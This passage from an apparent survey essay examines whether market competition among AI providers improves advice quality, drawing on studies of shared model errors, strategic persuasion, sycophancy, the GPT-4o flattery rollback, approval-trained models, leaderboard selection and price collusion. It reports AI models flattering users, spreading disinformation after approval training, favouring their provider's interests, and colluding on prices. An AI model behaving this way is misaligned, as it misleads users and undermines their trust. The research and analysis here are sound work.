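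Hedden and Raghavan take another objection more seriously. If a hiring platform stops showing a good candidate because the first few recruiters scrolled past, it never learns it was wrong. In their simulations, separate groups that did not share information with each other were together better at finding the best option than one group that shared everything, because one group's early bad luck did not mislead the others.

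### Training models that fail separately

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether several accurate models trained on one dataset can avoid failing the same people. The answer depends on why the models fail. Suppose that one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and the dataset contains 1,000 people. There is a 37% chance that the dataset includes nobody from the group, in which case every model trained on it may reject everyone in the group. Training more models on the same data does not help, but increasing the dataset to 5,000 people reduces the chance of missing the group to 0.7%.

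Other errors come from randomness in training, such as the order of the training examples. Cohen and colleagues prove that retraining can help with these errors if the training method is pointwise replicable, meaning that with the random choices held fixed, the prediction for any given person rarely changes from one dataset to another. A person's result then depends mostly on the random choices, so each run with new random choices gives them a new chance.

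Let *q* be the chance that one run gets a person wrong, and ρ the chance that two datasets lead to different predictions for that person. If *q* is below a half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of datasets, the chance that *k* runs all fail is at most (2*q* + √ρ)^*k*. For example, if *q* = 5% and ρ = 1%, the chance that three runs all fail is at most 0.8% on at least 90% of datasets. However, replicable training needs a lot of data, and it is usually more efficient to train a small number of models each on a separate part of a larger dataset.

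These results concern yes-or-no predictions, and Cohen and colleagues did not test them on language models. Still, they suggest that rival providers who learn from much the same public text will share its gaps, even if their training differs in other ways. Using independent data does not require separate models. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, one shared ranking that averaged all the firms' independent estimates did slightly better than letting each firm use its own, although somebody has to pay for those estimates.

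### Differences that remain

Models that fail on the same questions can still differ in how badly they fail. On Spiro's forecasting questions, Gemini overestimated the chance of "yes" by 14 percentage points on average, GPT-4o by 12 and Claude by 7. On the 414 questions whose answers the models had probably not seen, Claude also had the lowest average squared error, with 0.212 against 0.242 for GPT-4o and 0.248 for Gemini. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The human forecasters' combined prediction scored 0.100, although they could follow the news while a question was open. A user would have gained a little by choosing the best of the three models, and probably much more by consulting the human forecast.

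Models also differ in how they handle a request that has many good answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 answers offered several, and five of the models gave most of these. The same five supplied most of the less common metaphors, so their users were more likely to see a metaphor other than time as a river.

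## Can competition give users good advice when no provider shares their aims?

A model can be accurate and still give bad advice if its provider gains from what the user does next. In the market-share games, providers cared only about being chosen. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that care about the user's final decision, whether or not she used their model to reach it.

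In the game, each provider commits to a conversation rule, which specifies how its model responds at every point in a conversation. A provider makes this kind of commitment when it trains a model and fixes its weights. The user knows the rules, decides how to question the models, and then takes an action. Everyone's payoff depends on that action and on facts that the models know more about than the user does. The game extends Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics that studies how someone who controls information can influence a person who reasons correctly.

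### Two drug companies and one doctor

The paper's main illustration is a doctor who consults medical models, each biased towards its sponsor's drugs. Suppose drug A is right for 60% of patients and drug B for the other 40%, and only the models can identify which drug a patient needs. The right drug gives a patient a benefit of 10 and the wrong one a benefit of 4. The doctor cares only about this benefit. Each provider values it too, but gains an extra 8 whenever the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Provider A, whose sponsor makes drug A, therefore prefers that drug even for a patient who needs drug B, because 4 + 8 is more than 10.

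If A is the only provider, it does best by revealing nothing. The doctor then prescribes drug A to everyone, and the average benefit is 7.6. If B is the only provider, it recommends drug B to the 40% of patients who need it and to another 40% who don't. The doctor knows this recommendation is right half the time, which is just enough for her to follow it. The average benefit is again 7.6, so neither model helps patients. A single biased adviser can do some good in other settings. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study a user who guesses a series of yes-or-no facts while her adviser wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. They prove that the advice can raise her score to at most 1.5 times what she would get without it.

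Consulting both models is not enough if each provider acts as though it were the only one. A still reveals nothing, so the doctor learns only what B tells her. Collina and colleagues make the same point with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, each ignoring the other. The judge gets a payoff of 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone, while full information would give her 2.

The result changes when each provider takes the other into account.

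| Outcome | Average patient benefit | A's payoff | B's payoff | Providers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient gets drug A | 7.6 | 15.6 | 7.6 | 23.2 |
| B steers 80% of patients to drug B | 7.6 | 9.2 | 14.0 | 23.2 |
| The doctor learns everything | 10 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 28 |

The providers' combined payoff is always twice the patient benefit plus 8, because every prescription benefits exactly one sponsor. If the average benefit is below 10, the combined payoff is below 28, so at least one provider is earning less than it would if the doctor knew everything. That provider can gain by telling her everything, and its rival cannot undo that. For example, when A reveals nothing, B raises its payoff from 7.6 to 13.2 by being honest. The doctor therefore prescribes the right drug in every equilibrium.

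### The general condition and three kinds of user

The argument works because the user's utility is a weighted combination of the providers' utilities. In general, there must be weights *w*, none of them negative and adding up to one, and a constant *c* such that

| *w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u* | ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world. Here *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the providers' utilities, *u* is the user's, and ε is the largest mismatch. In the drug example the weights are a half each, *c* is −4 and ε is zero. No provider has to share the user's aims, and nobody has to know the weights. The user then loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser. The mismatch counts twice because the argument compares two outcomes, and the weighted combination can be off by ε in each.

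Collina and colleagues assume that the doctor can consult every model and responds optimally. They also assume that she could learn the best action from a perfectly aligned model, for instance because the conversation can convey all the model's relevant information. Since the providers all have the same information, she will make the same decisions whichever one switches to honesty.

This can fail if even an honest model can teach her only roughly how good each action is. An optimal user might reverse her decision because of a tiny difference between two estimates. A user who chooses with some error responds more gradually to such differences. She reports her current estimates truthfully in each round, and finally picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated value), so a higher λ means fewer mistakes. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, she loses at most ln(*n*)/λ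 by choosing between *n* actions this way. If honest advice leaves an error of up to η in her estimates, she can lose up to e^(4λη) − 1 more, because different honest providers might lead her to act differently.

With two actions and η = 0.001, these two losses are at most 0.07 and 0.04 when λ is 10. When λ is 100, they are at most 0.007 and 0.49, so a more careful user can have a weaker guarantee. The paper also proves that if what the user knows and what the model knows are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less once she has the other, then exchanging estimates eventually makes them accurate. But the proof requires about 6 × 10²⁶ rounds of conversation to get η down to 0.001 with 99% probability. Real conversations may converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

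A firm that tries every model and then signs a contract with the best one needs neither of these extra assumptions. If the weighted-combination condition holds, the firm does nearly as well as it could with a perfectly aligned provider in the same kind of conversation. In the drug example, each provider can win such a user by offering a model that misdirects slightly fewer patients than its rival's. Suppose the doctor uses B's model, which wrongly steers 20% of all patients to drug B. Provider A earns 12, but it can win the doctor and earn about 15.2 by offering a model that wrongly steers only 19% to drug A. B then gains by offering 18%, and this continues until neither model misdirects anyone. The providers compete because the chosen model determines the prescriptions, even though nobody pays them for being chosen.

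### Do preferences fit the condition?

ε might be small if every provider tries to serve the user's interests and errs in a random direction, because the errors would then average out. With ten actions and ten states of the world, the paper's formula requires 415 independent providers to keep ε below 0.1 with 95% probability, and the user could still lose 0.2. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that real models are far from independent.

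Collina and colleagues tested the idea with different versions of one model. GPT-4.1 mini, told to judge as an everyday person would, rated 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. These ratings represented the user's preferences, and the same model given 100 rewordings of the instructions stood in for the providers. The best weighted combination of these versions had a squared error 52% lower than the best single version. When the target was people's average film ratings from MovieLens, the reduction was 71%, or 75% if the weights did not have to sum to one. A simple average did much worse than the weighted combination, and on films it was worse than the best single version.

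The third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to survey questions from Americans and nine language models. For randomly chosen respondents, the best weighted combination of models was consistently closer to the person's answers than the best single model. This result is encouraging, but none of the three tests used models designed to sell something, and all three measure average error, while ε is the largest error over every action and state.

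The researchers also computed equilibria in small markets of up to six providers, where the user tests all the models and keeps one. Her payoff never fell below the theoretical minimum, though it sometimes equalled it. Adding a second provider usually helped her considerably. According to the conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition does not always help when the condition fails.

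One of these markets shows how the gains build up. Suppose its three situations are equally likely. Each has its own specialised action, which is worth 0.92 to the user. A safe action is worth 0.78 to her in all three situations. Each of three providers has one favourite situation, in which it values the specialised action at 0.95. It values the specialised action at only 0.10 in the other two situations, and the safe action at 0.70 in all three.

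| Providers competing | Situations in which the user gets the specialised action | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One | Its favourite | 0.83 |
| Two | Both favourites | 0.87 |
| Three | All three | 0.92 |

The first provider's advice leaves the second with an average payoff of 0.50. The second enters because it can raise that to 0.58 by winning the user with an offer that covers both favourites. That offer leaves the third provider with 0.30, which it can raise to 0.38 by recommending the best action everywhere.

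### Many users who want different things

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, February 2026) extends the game to many users, each of whom picks one provider. In the personalised version, a provider can set a different conversation rule for each user, as a chatbot with a memory can. In the anonymous version, a provider must use one rule for everyone, as the maker of an open-weight model does.

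Suppose Ann and Ben can each choose one of 100 suppliers or none. The right supplier is worth 1 to each of them, choosing none is worth 0.05, and a blind guess is worth 0.01 on average. Provider 1 gets 0.25 if Ann chooses the right supplier and 0.75 if Ben chooses none. Provider 2 has the same preferences with Ann and Ben swapped. These numbers are for an example in the paper.

With one rule for everyone, both providers can stay silent in equilibrium. Ann and Ben then choose no supplier, and each provider gets 0.75. If either provider named the right supplier, both users would learn it and each provider's payoff would drop to 0.25. With personalised rules, provider 1 can tell Ann without telling Ben, which raises its payoff from 0.75 to 1. Provider 2 has the same reason to tell Ben. Each user then gets 1 instead of 0.05, and each provider gets 0.25.

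A weaker condition is therefore enough when providers personalise their models. Each provider's utility must be roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and each user's utility must be close to a weighted combination of the providers' parts for her. The earlier argument then applies to each user separately. In every equilibrium, each user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all the providers share.

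For a single model that serves everyone, Collina and colleagues assume that each provider's own utility is close to a weighted combination of the users' utilities. No provider then gains much when a user does badly, whereas both providers did in the earlier example. Every user must also matter to at least one provider, and the guarantee is simplest when a provider can reveal everything it knows. Even under these assumptions, adding a user can make the existing users worse off. In one of the paper's examples, a provider wants to keep a new user uninformed, so it stops informing its original user too, whose payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. Adding users cannot cause this harm when the rules are personalised.

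The stronger condition was also harder to meet in tests on OpinionQA that treated demographic groups as the users. Its fitting errors were 30% to 40% larger, and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 2/λ times the error, where λ is now the largest weight any provider gives the user. For the worst-served political group, 1/λ was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. Adding one or two providers cut 1/λ by orders of magnitude. Even when 1/λ is 7, an error of 0.02 would allow a loss of 0.28.

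When providers personalise their models, a user learns less from other people's reviews about what each provider would tell her. The theory leaves out this drawback.

### Biases that all providers share

Every treatment in the drug example has a sponsor. Suppose some patients would get a benefit of 10 from a generic drug with no sponsor, and 8 from either branded drug. If the doctor can't identify these patients and divides them evenly between drugs A and B, each provider averages 8 + 4 = 12 per patient. Each would get only 10 if these patients took the generic, so neither gains by identifying them to the doctor. Advice to do a task without AI may also lack a sponsor, if *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) is right that designers' overriding incentive is to maximise usage.

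More competition can fix the first problem. With five branded drugs, each sponsor would get only a fifth of the sales and its provider would average 9.6, so the provider would rather reveal the generic. But competition cannot dilute a bias that every provider has in full. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate salaries. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched other jobs. The gap was in the same direction for all 11, so no set of non-negative weights can cancel it. The cause may be training data more than any provider's aims, in which case even sincere providers could mislead users.

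The real medical market also differs from the example. About 65% of American doctors use one free service, OpenEvidence, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence's $12B Valuation?* (2026) reports that drug advertising has taken the service's annual revenue past $100 million. The theory relies on rival sponsored models, but here many drug companies buy space on a single service, whether or not the advertising affects its answers.

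### Can users tell what they are getting?

The theory assumes that users know each model's conversation rule. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, show how hard these rules can be to know. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, after mentioning an investment in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was another firm. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. In another test, a user choosing between two jobs asked only for relevant research. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making dull jobs more interesting in 50% of its answers when the dull job was at Anthropic, and in 15% when taking the dull job meant leaving Anthropic.

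These results fit the weighted-combination condition quite well, because on these questions all the weight could go on the unbiased GPT models. But a user would have difficulty knowing which models are unbiased. Most models mentioned a possible bias in under 1% of their answers about jobs, although Fable 5 did so in about 55% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer. Betley and colleagues found the biases by comparing many answers to questions that differed only in the companies named. A user who asks once sees nothing unusual, so she would need independent testers to make these comparisons for her.

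Even a thorough test is useful only if the provider keeps to the same rule afterwards. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that language models cannot bind themselves to a verified policy, and that their advice is better described as cheap talk, in which the adviser chooses what to say after seeing the facts. In the standard version, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the adviser wants the user's choice to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.04, the adviser can credibly reveal only which of at most four ranges contains the truth. If it is 0.12, the adviser can reveal only whether the truth is above or below 0.26. Open-weight models come closer to commitment because a user can keep the copy she tested. The provider of a closed model can change it after the test, but risks losing customers who notice.

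Users may also be unable to judge advice after they have followed it. If the doctor cannot detect a difference of less than one point in average patient benefit, she will not switch to an honest model from one that misdirects up to a sixth of her patients. A second opinion may not help. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an adviser who knows that the user will consult an AI can adjust its recommendation to offset the AI's. For example, the adviser may want the user to choose 60 when the AI will recommend 50. If she averages the two recommendations, the adviser can get that result by recommending 70. This works less well when the adviser cannot predict whether she will consult the AI or what it will recommend. Competition will also reward flattery if users prefer it to good advice.

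### Collusion

The guarantees assume that providers act separately, but they might agree on what to tell users. In the drug example an agreement would be harmless, because the providers' total payoff is highest when the doctor learns everything. A company that owned both drugs would therefore tell her the truth. In the market with three situations, however, all three providers would gain by agreeing to recommend only the safe action. Each provider's payoff would rise from 0.38 to 0.70, while the user's would fall from 0.92 to 0.78.

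AI agents can sometimes reach such arrangements on prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) simulated markets in which the same model set every firm's price. On the paper's index of collusion, Claude markets averaged 0.79 and Gemini markets 0.72, compared with 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT agents followed one another to prices above the monopoly level, so a low score did not mean customers paid less. Colluding on advice would probably be harder, because a provider can see a rival's prices but not what the rival tells each user in private.

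### People outside the conversation

All these guarantees concern user welfare, and what a user wants may harm others. Suppose someone asks for help with a fraudulent email. If every provider gives enough weight to the victim's loss, no weighted combination of their utilities matches the fraudster's, and all of them can refuse in equilibrium. But if even one provider shares the fraudster's aims, putting all the weight on that provider satisfies the condition, and competition gives the fraudster the best help available. A bias shared by all providers can therefore protect a fraud victim, even though it can also hide a generic drug from a doctor.

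## Does winning users' approval reward flattery and deception?

A provider can give biased advice even if it doesn't care what the user decides. If it trains its models on the responses users choose or rate highly, and users like to hear that they are right, the models will learn to agree with them. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them more than the facts justify.

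### When flattery wins customers

Suppose users ask two providers' models whether their business plans are sound, and 60% of the plans are bad. The honest provider's model praises only the good plans, while the flattering provider's model praises all of them. When both models praise a plan, users split evenly between the providers. When only the flattering model praises it, two thirds of users choose that model's provider.

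The honest provider gets half of the 40% of users with good plans and a third of the 60% with bad ones, so its market share is 40%. It can get back to 50% by flattering too. In equilibrium both providers praise every plan, neither has gained any users, and everyone with a bad plan gets bad advice.

Now suppose that a fraction L of the users the flattering provider misled find out when their plans fail, and switch to the honest provider. The misled users are two thirds of the flattering provider's 60% share, or 40% of all users, so the honest provider's share rises to 0.4 + 0.4L. That is 50% if a quarter of them find out and 60% if half do. If more than a quarter find out, each provider does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

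A quarter may be harder to reach than it sounds, because honest advice leaves little evidence of its value. A user who drops a bad plan because a model criticised it never sees it fail. If she goes ahead and the plan fails, that is only weak evidence that the criticism was right, because good plans sometimes fail too.

Losing a customer must also cost the provider something. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models users who leave for good after an error they notice. If careful checking costs $1 per customer each month and skipping it raises the chance of a noticed error by five percentage points, a provider will check only when it expects to earn at least $20 from a customer who stays. Competition in the model therefore lowers prices only to the point where keeping customers is still worth the cost of checking.

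Users who know a little about a question are harder to fool. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a user who must pick between an expert, who knows the truth, and a quack, who knows nothing. Each wants only to be picked. The truth is a number from −1 to 1, and the user has a rough estimate of it that is off by no more than a known amount. She can reject any adviser whose answer differs from her estimate by more than that amount.

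If the known amount is 0.5, a quack who answers 0 passes this check half the time, and one who answers 1 passes only a quarter of the time. If the user tossed a coin to choose whenever both advisers passed, she would reward moderate answers. But she can cancel that advantage by choosing the adviser with the more extreme answer more often, and the expert then tells the truth in the equilibrium that is best for her. Under less simplified assumptions, the expert is still truthful, while the quack tends to give answers that the user already finds plausible. These results assume that she wants to find the expert, and a user who mainly wants to hear that she is right would choose differently.

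### Do users prefer flattery?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. On 2,000 posts where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

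Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. Those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so these differences could come from the flattery, the criticism or both. According to the preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would dislike being told this, and it might well change their minds.

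*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a test with 1,099 participants, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but some of the effect they found on judgement may be due to their critical chatbot.

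The preference for flattery held in the fairer comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, users of the flattering chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral one did, but were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users are unlikely to suspect the chatbot when they find their friends a little less satisfying, so a provider would rarely lose customers over this kind of harm.

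However, users do not always prefer more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Each participant first stated which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to none. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

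Naveed and Fain (2026) help reconcile these results in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured how often it agreed with users' stated opinions and how often it answered factual questions correctly after a user had repeatedly pushed for another answer.

| Version of the model | Agreed with the user's opinion | Right under pressure |
|---|---|---|
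| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to agree and validate | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 people then used these versions, or a mildly flattering fourth one, to discuss politics or improve an email. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the default. The flattering versions got no better ratings than the default. A provider would therefore risk losing approval by making its model more candid, but would gain little by making it more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that current models may already give close to the amount of validation that users like best.

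Users also seem to object to some kinds of flattery more than others. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people trusted a chatbot less the more obsequious they found it, but their trust was almost unrelated to how uncritically it agreed with them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that flattering language had the weakest connection with people's decisions, and that the balance of arguments for and against the user's leaning had the strongest. Users may therefore distrust a gushing tone but miss one-sided arguments, which influence them more.

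Even one-sided advice can be better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push people further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect in either direction, so the main harm from extra flattery in this experiment was the loss of useful advice.

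### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check".

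OpenAI's standard test results looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch,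 and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when users like the new model.

This is good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery, since OpenAI itself thinks the ratings probably contributed. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of competition. OpenAI does not mention any rival in its account, and a company with no competitors might also train on thumbs-up ratings because they are cheap and plentiful.

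*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' posts about ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about it, and only 1.3% reported a loss of trust. ChatGPT's encouragement had convinced one user that a project would succeed, and the user learned too late that it would not.

### Training models to win an audience

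Deployers can also train models to win approval from people such as customers or voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to do this in three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods from their Amazon descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. A third model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who compared two messages, commented on them and chose one.

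El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model on the messages that most of the audience chose. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

According to the paper's abstract, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The election models' vote share rose by 4.9%, their disinformation by 22.3% and their populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%.

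The gains are percentage points above 50% in contests against the untrained model, so "6.3%" means the trained model won 56.3% of the time. The harms are relative increases, often from a low starting rate. The sales and election figures combine results from different trained models. The 6.3% comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% comes from Llama with text feedback. The table groups results by model.

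| Task | Model and method | Wins against untrained model | Harmful messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation 5.08% → 6.41% |
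| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation 7.78% → 5.53% |

The sales result is fragile, because an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% is only about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and the untrained model's rate was 2.54% in two of its checks, the same as the trained model's rate in two of its checks. Qwen's increase on social media is much more convincing, because all three checks gave 1.6% to 1.8% before training and 4.7% to 4.9% after it. One of the false posts gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

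Training worsened all five kinds of harm in both models, except for Llama's disinformation on social media. The results were less consistent when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts. Misrepresentation and populism again increased, by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

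El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches, one from Llama before training with text feedback and one from after. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But they never received the products, so L in the earlier example was zero. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. A real buyer might notice that and complain.

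*Moloch's Bargain* studies models competing for audiences, not providers competing for subscribers. Training the models also required no outside rival, because the audience chose between messages that the same model had written. A monopolist could get the same result by testing several of its own advertisements and keeping the most popular.

### Choosing models for a public ranking

Providers compete for approval most openly on the LM Arena leaderboard, formerly Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of its contests between pairs of models and found that some providers had tested many private versions of a model and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

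Picking the best of several scores raises the published score both through luck and through real differences between versions. Suppose ten versions are equally good, but chance moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average, and this error will fade as new votes come in. If instead the versions differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the favourite will be about 31 points above the average version, and its lead will last.

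Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. These tests show that selection can change a ranking, but the margins of error overlap in both pairs, so the results provide little evidence of the usual size of the effect. The paper's simulation does not settle the size either, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

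Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as votes accumulate. It also said that any provider may test private versions, and promised to mark a score as provisional if the model's provider had tested more than ten versions at once. Arena has an interest in defending its leaderboard, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

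Arena argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, which is true only to the extent that votes measure quality. If voters prefer agreeable answers, choosing the most popular of 27 versions will tend to select an agreeable one, which will also do well in new votes. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the winning versions were more flattering. They found that training on Arena data could raise a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human voters. The result still suggests that a provider can make a model better at pleasing a particular judge without improving it much on other tasks.

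### Is competition the cause?

The experiments give fairly good evidence that many users like validation, at least up to a point, and that training models on users' approval can produce flattery or falsehoods. None of them varies the number of providers, so they don't show whether a model with fewer rivals would flatter less.

Conlon and Schwardmann offer some indirect evidence. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear rise or fall in sycophancy over time, although the number of providers was growing quickly. If competition steadily increased flattery, a rise would probably be visible. The default version of GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, still agreed with most of the opinions users stated. These results are consistent with a market in which every provider has settled near the amount of flattery users like.

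Business customers may discourage flattery and deception. A firm that uses an agent to write code soon sees whether the code runs, and many firms already pay two providers, so they can move their work to the more reliable one. The pressure is probably weaker when a manager asks a chatbot to assess her strategy, because she may not learn for years whether it works and can blame other causes if it fails.

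Independent tests could help users who would never discover on their own that a model had misled them. If only 15% of misled users learn the truth from experience, tests or reviews that reached another 10% of them would bring the total to 25%, the share at which honesty benefits the provider in the earlier example. Naveed and Fain's comparison shows that researchers already have suitable tests. But a published score will not change the market if users read it and still choose the flattering model, as some of the people who posted about ChatGPT might.

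A provider without rivals would face a similar choice between flattery and honesty. Some users would give up on AI after hearing criticism, and others would give up after finding out that it had misled them, so flattery would keep more users if the first group was larger. A rival lets both groups switch providers instead. Competition can therefore increase the incentive to flatter or the incentive to be honest, depending on how often users find out that they were misled.

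## Does the market pay for enough everyday safety?

A person who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never find out it was bad, but a firm that puts the chatbot in its product will hear some of the complaints. If a travel agency's chatbot insults a customer or invents a refund rule, the agency may lose bookings or have to pay compensation. Such firms therefore have a reason to pay for safer models. This reasoning applies mainly to everyday failures, not catastrophes, because toxic output, bad advice and help with misuse recur often enough for firms to learn what they cost.

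### A provider and its competing deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that serves several competing deployers. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. It then bargains with each deployer over a fee. Next, each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own product, and finally the deployers compete for customers. Only the deployers pay for accidents, through fines or a damaged reputation. A deployer's cost per sale, before the fee, is

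c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data, counting the untrained baseline as 1, and k is the data the deployer adds. The provider's data is less relevant to any one product, so ρ is below 1. The exponent β measures how quickly data reduces accidents. The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents at the baseline.

Suppose six travel agencies use the same model and each sells 10 million bookings. Let b = $1, β = 1 and ρ = 0.5, so nine batches of the provider's data help an agency as much as three of its own. A batch costs $100,000, whoever collects it. The agencies' services are close substitutes, with γ = 0.8 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

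An agency that cuts its cost by one cent per booking saves $100,000 on its current sales. It can also expand at its rivals' expense. With m deployers, its total gain is the direct saving multiplied by

2(2 + γ(m − 2)) / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))],

which is 1.44 here, so it gains $144,000. Its five rivals together lose $111,000, and customers gain $83,000. The companies' joint profit therefore rises by only $33,000. Each agency ignores its rivals' losses, so it invests more in safety than the joint-profit benchmark.

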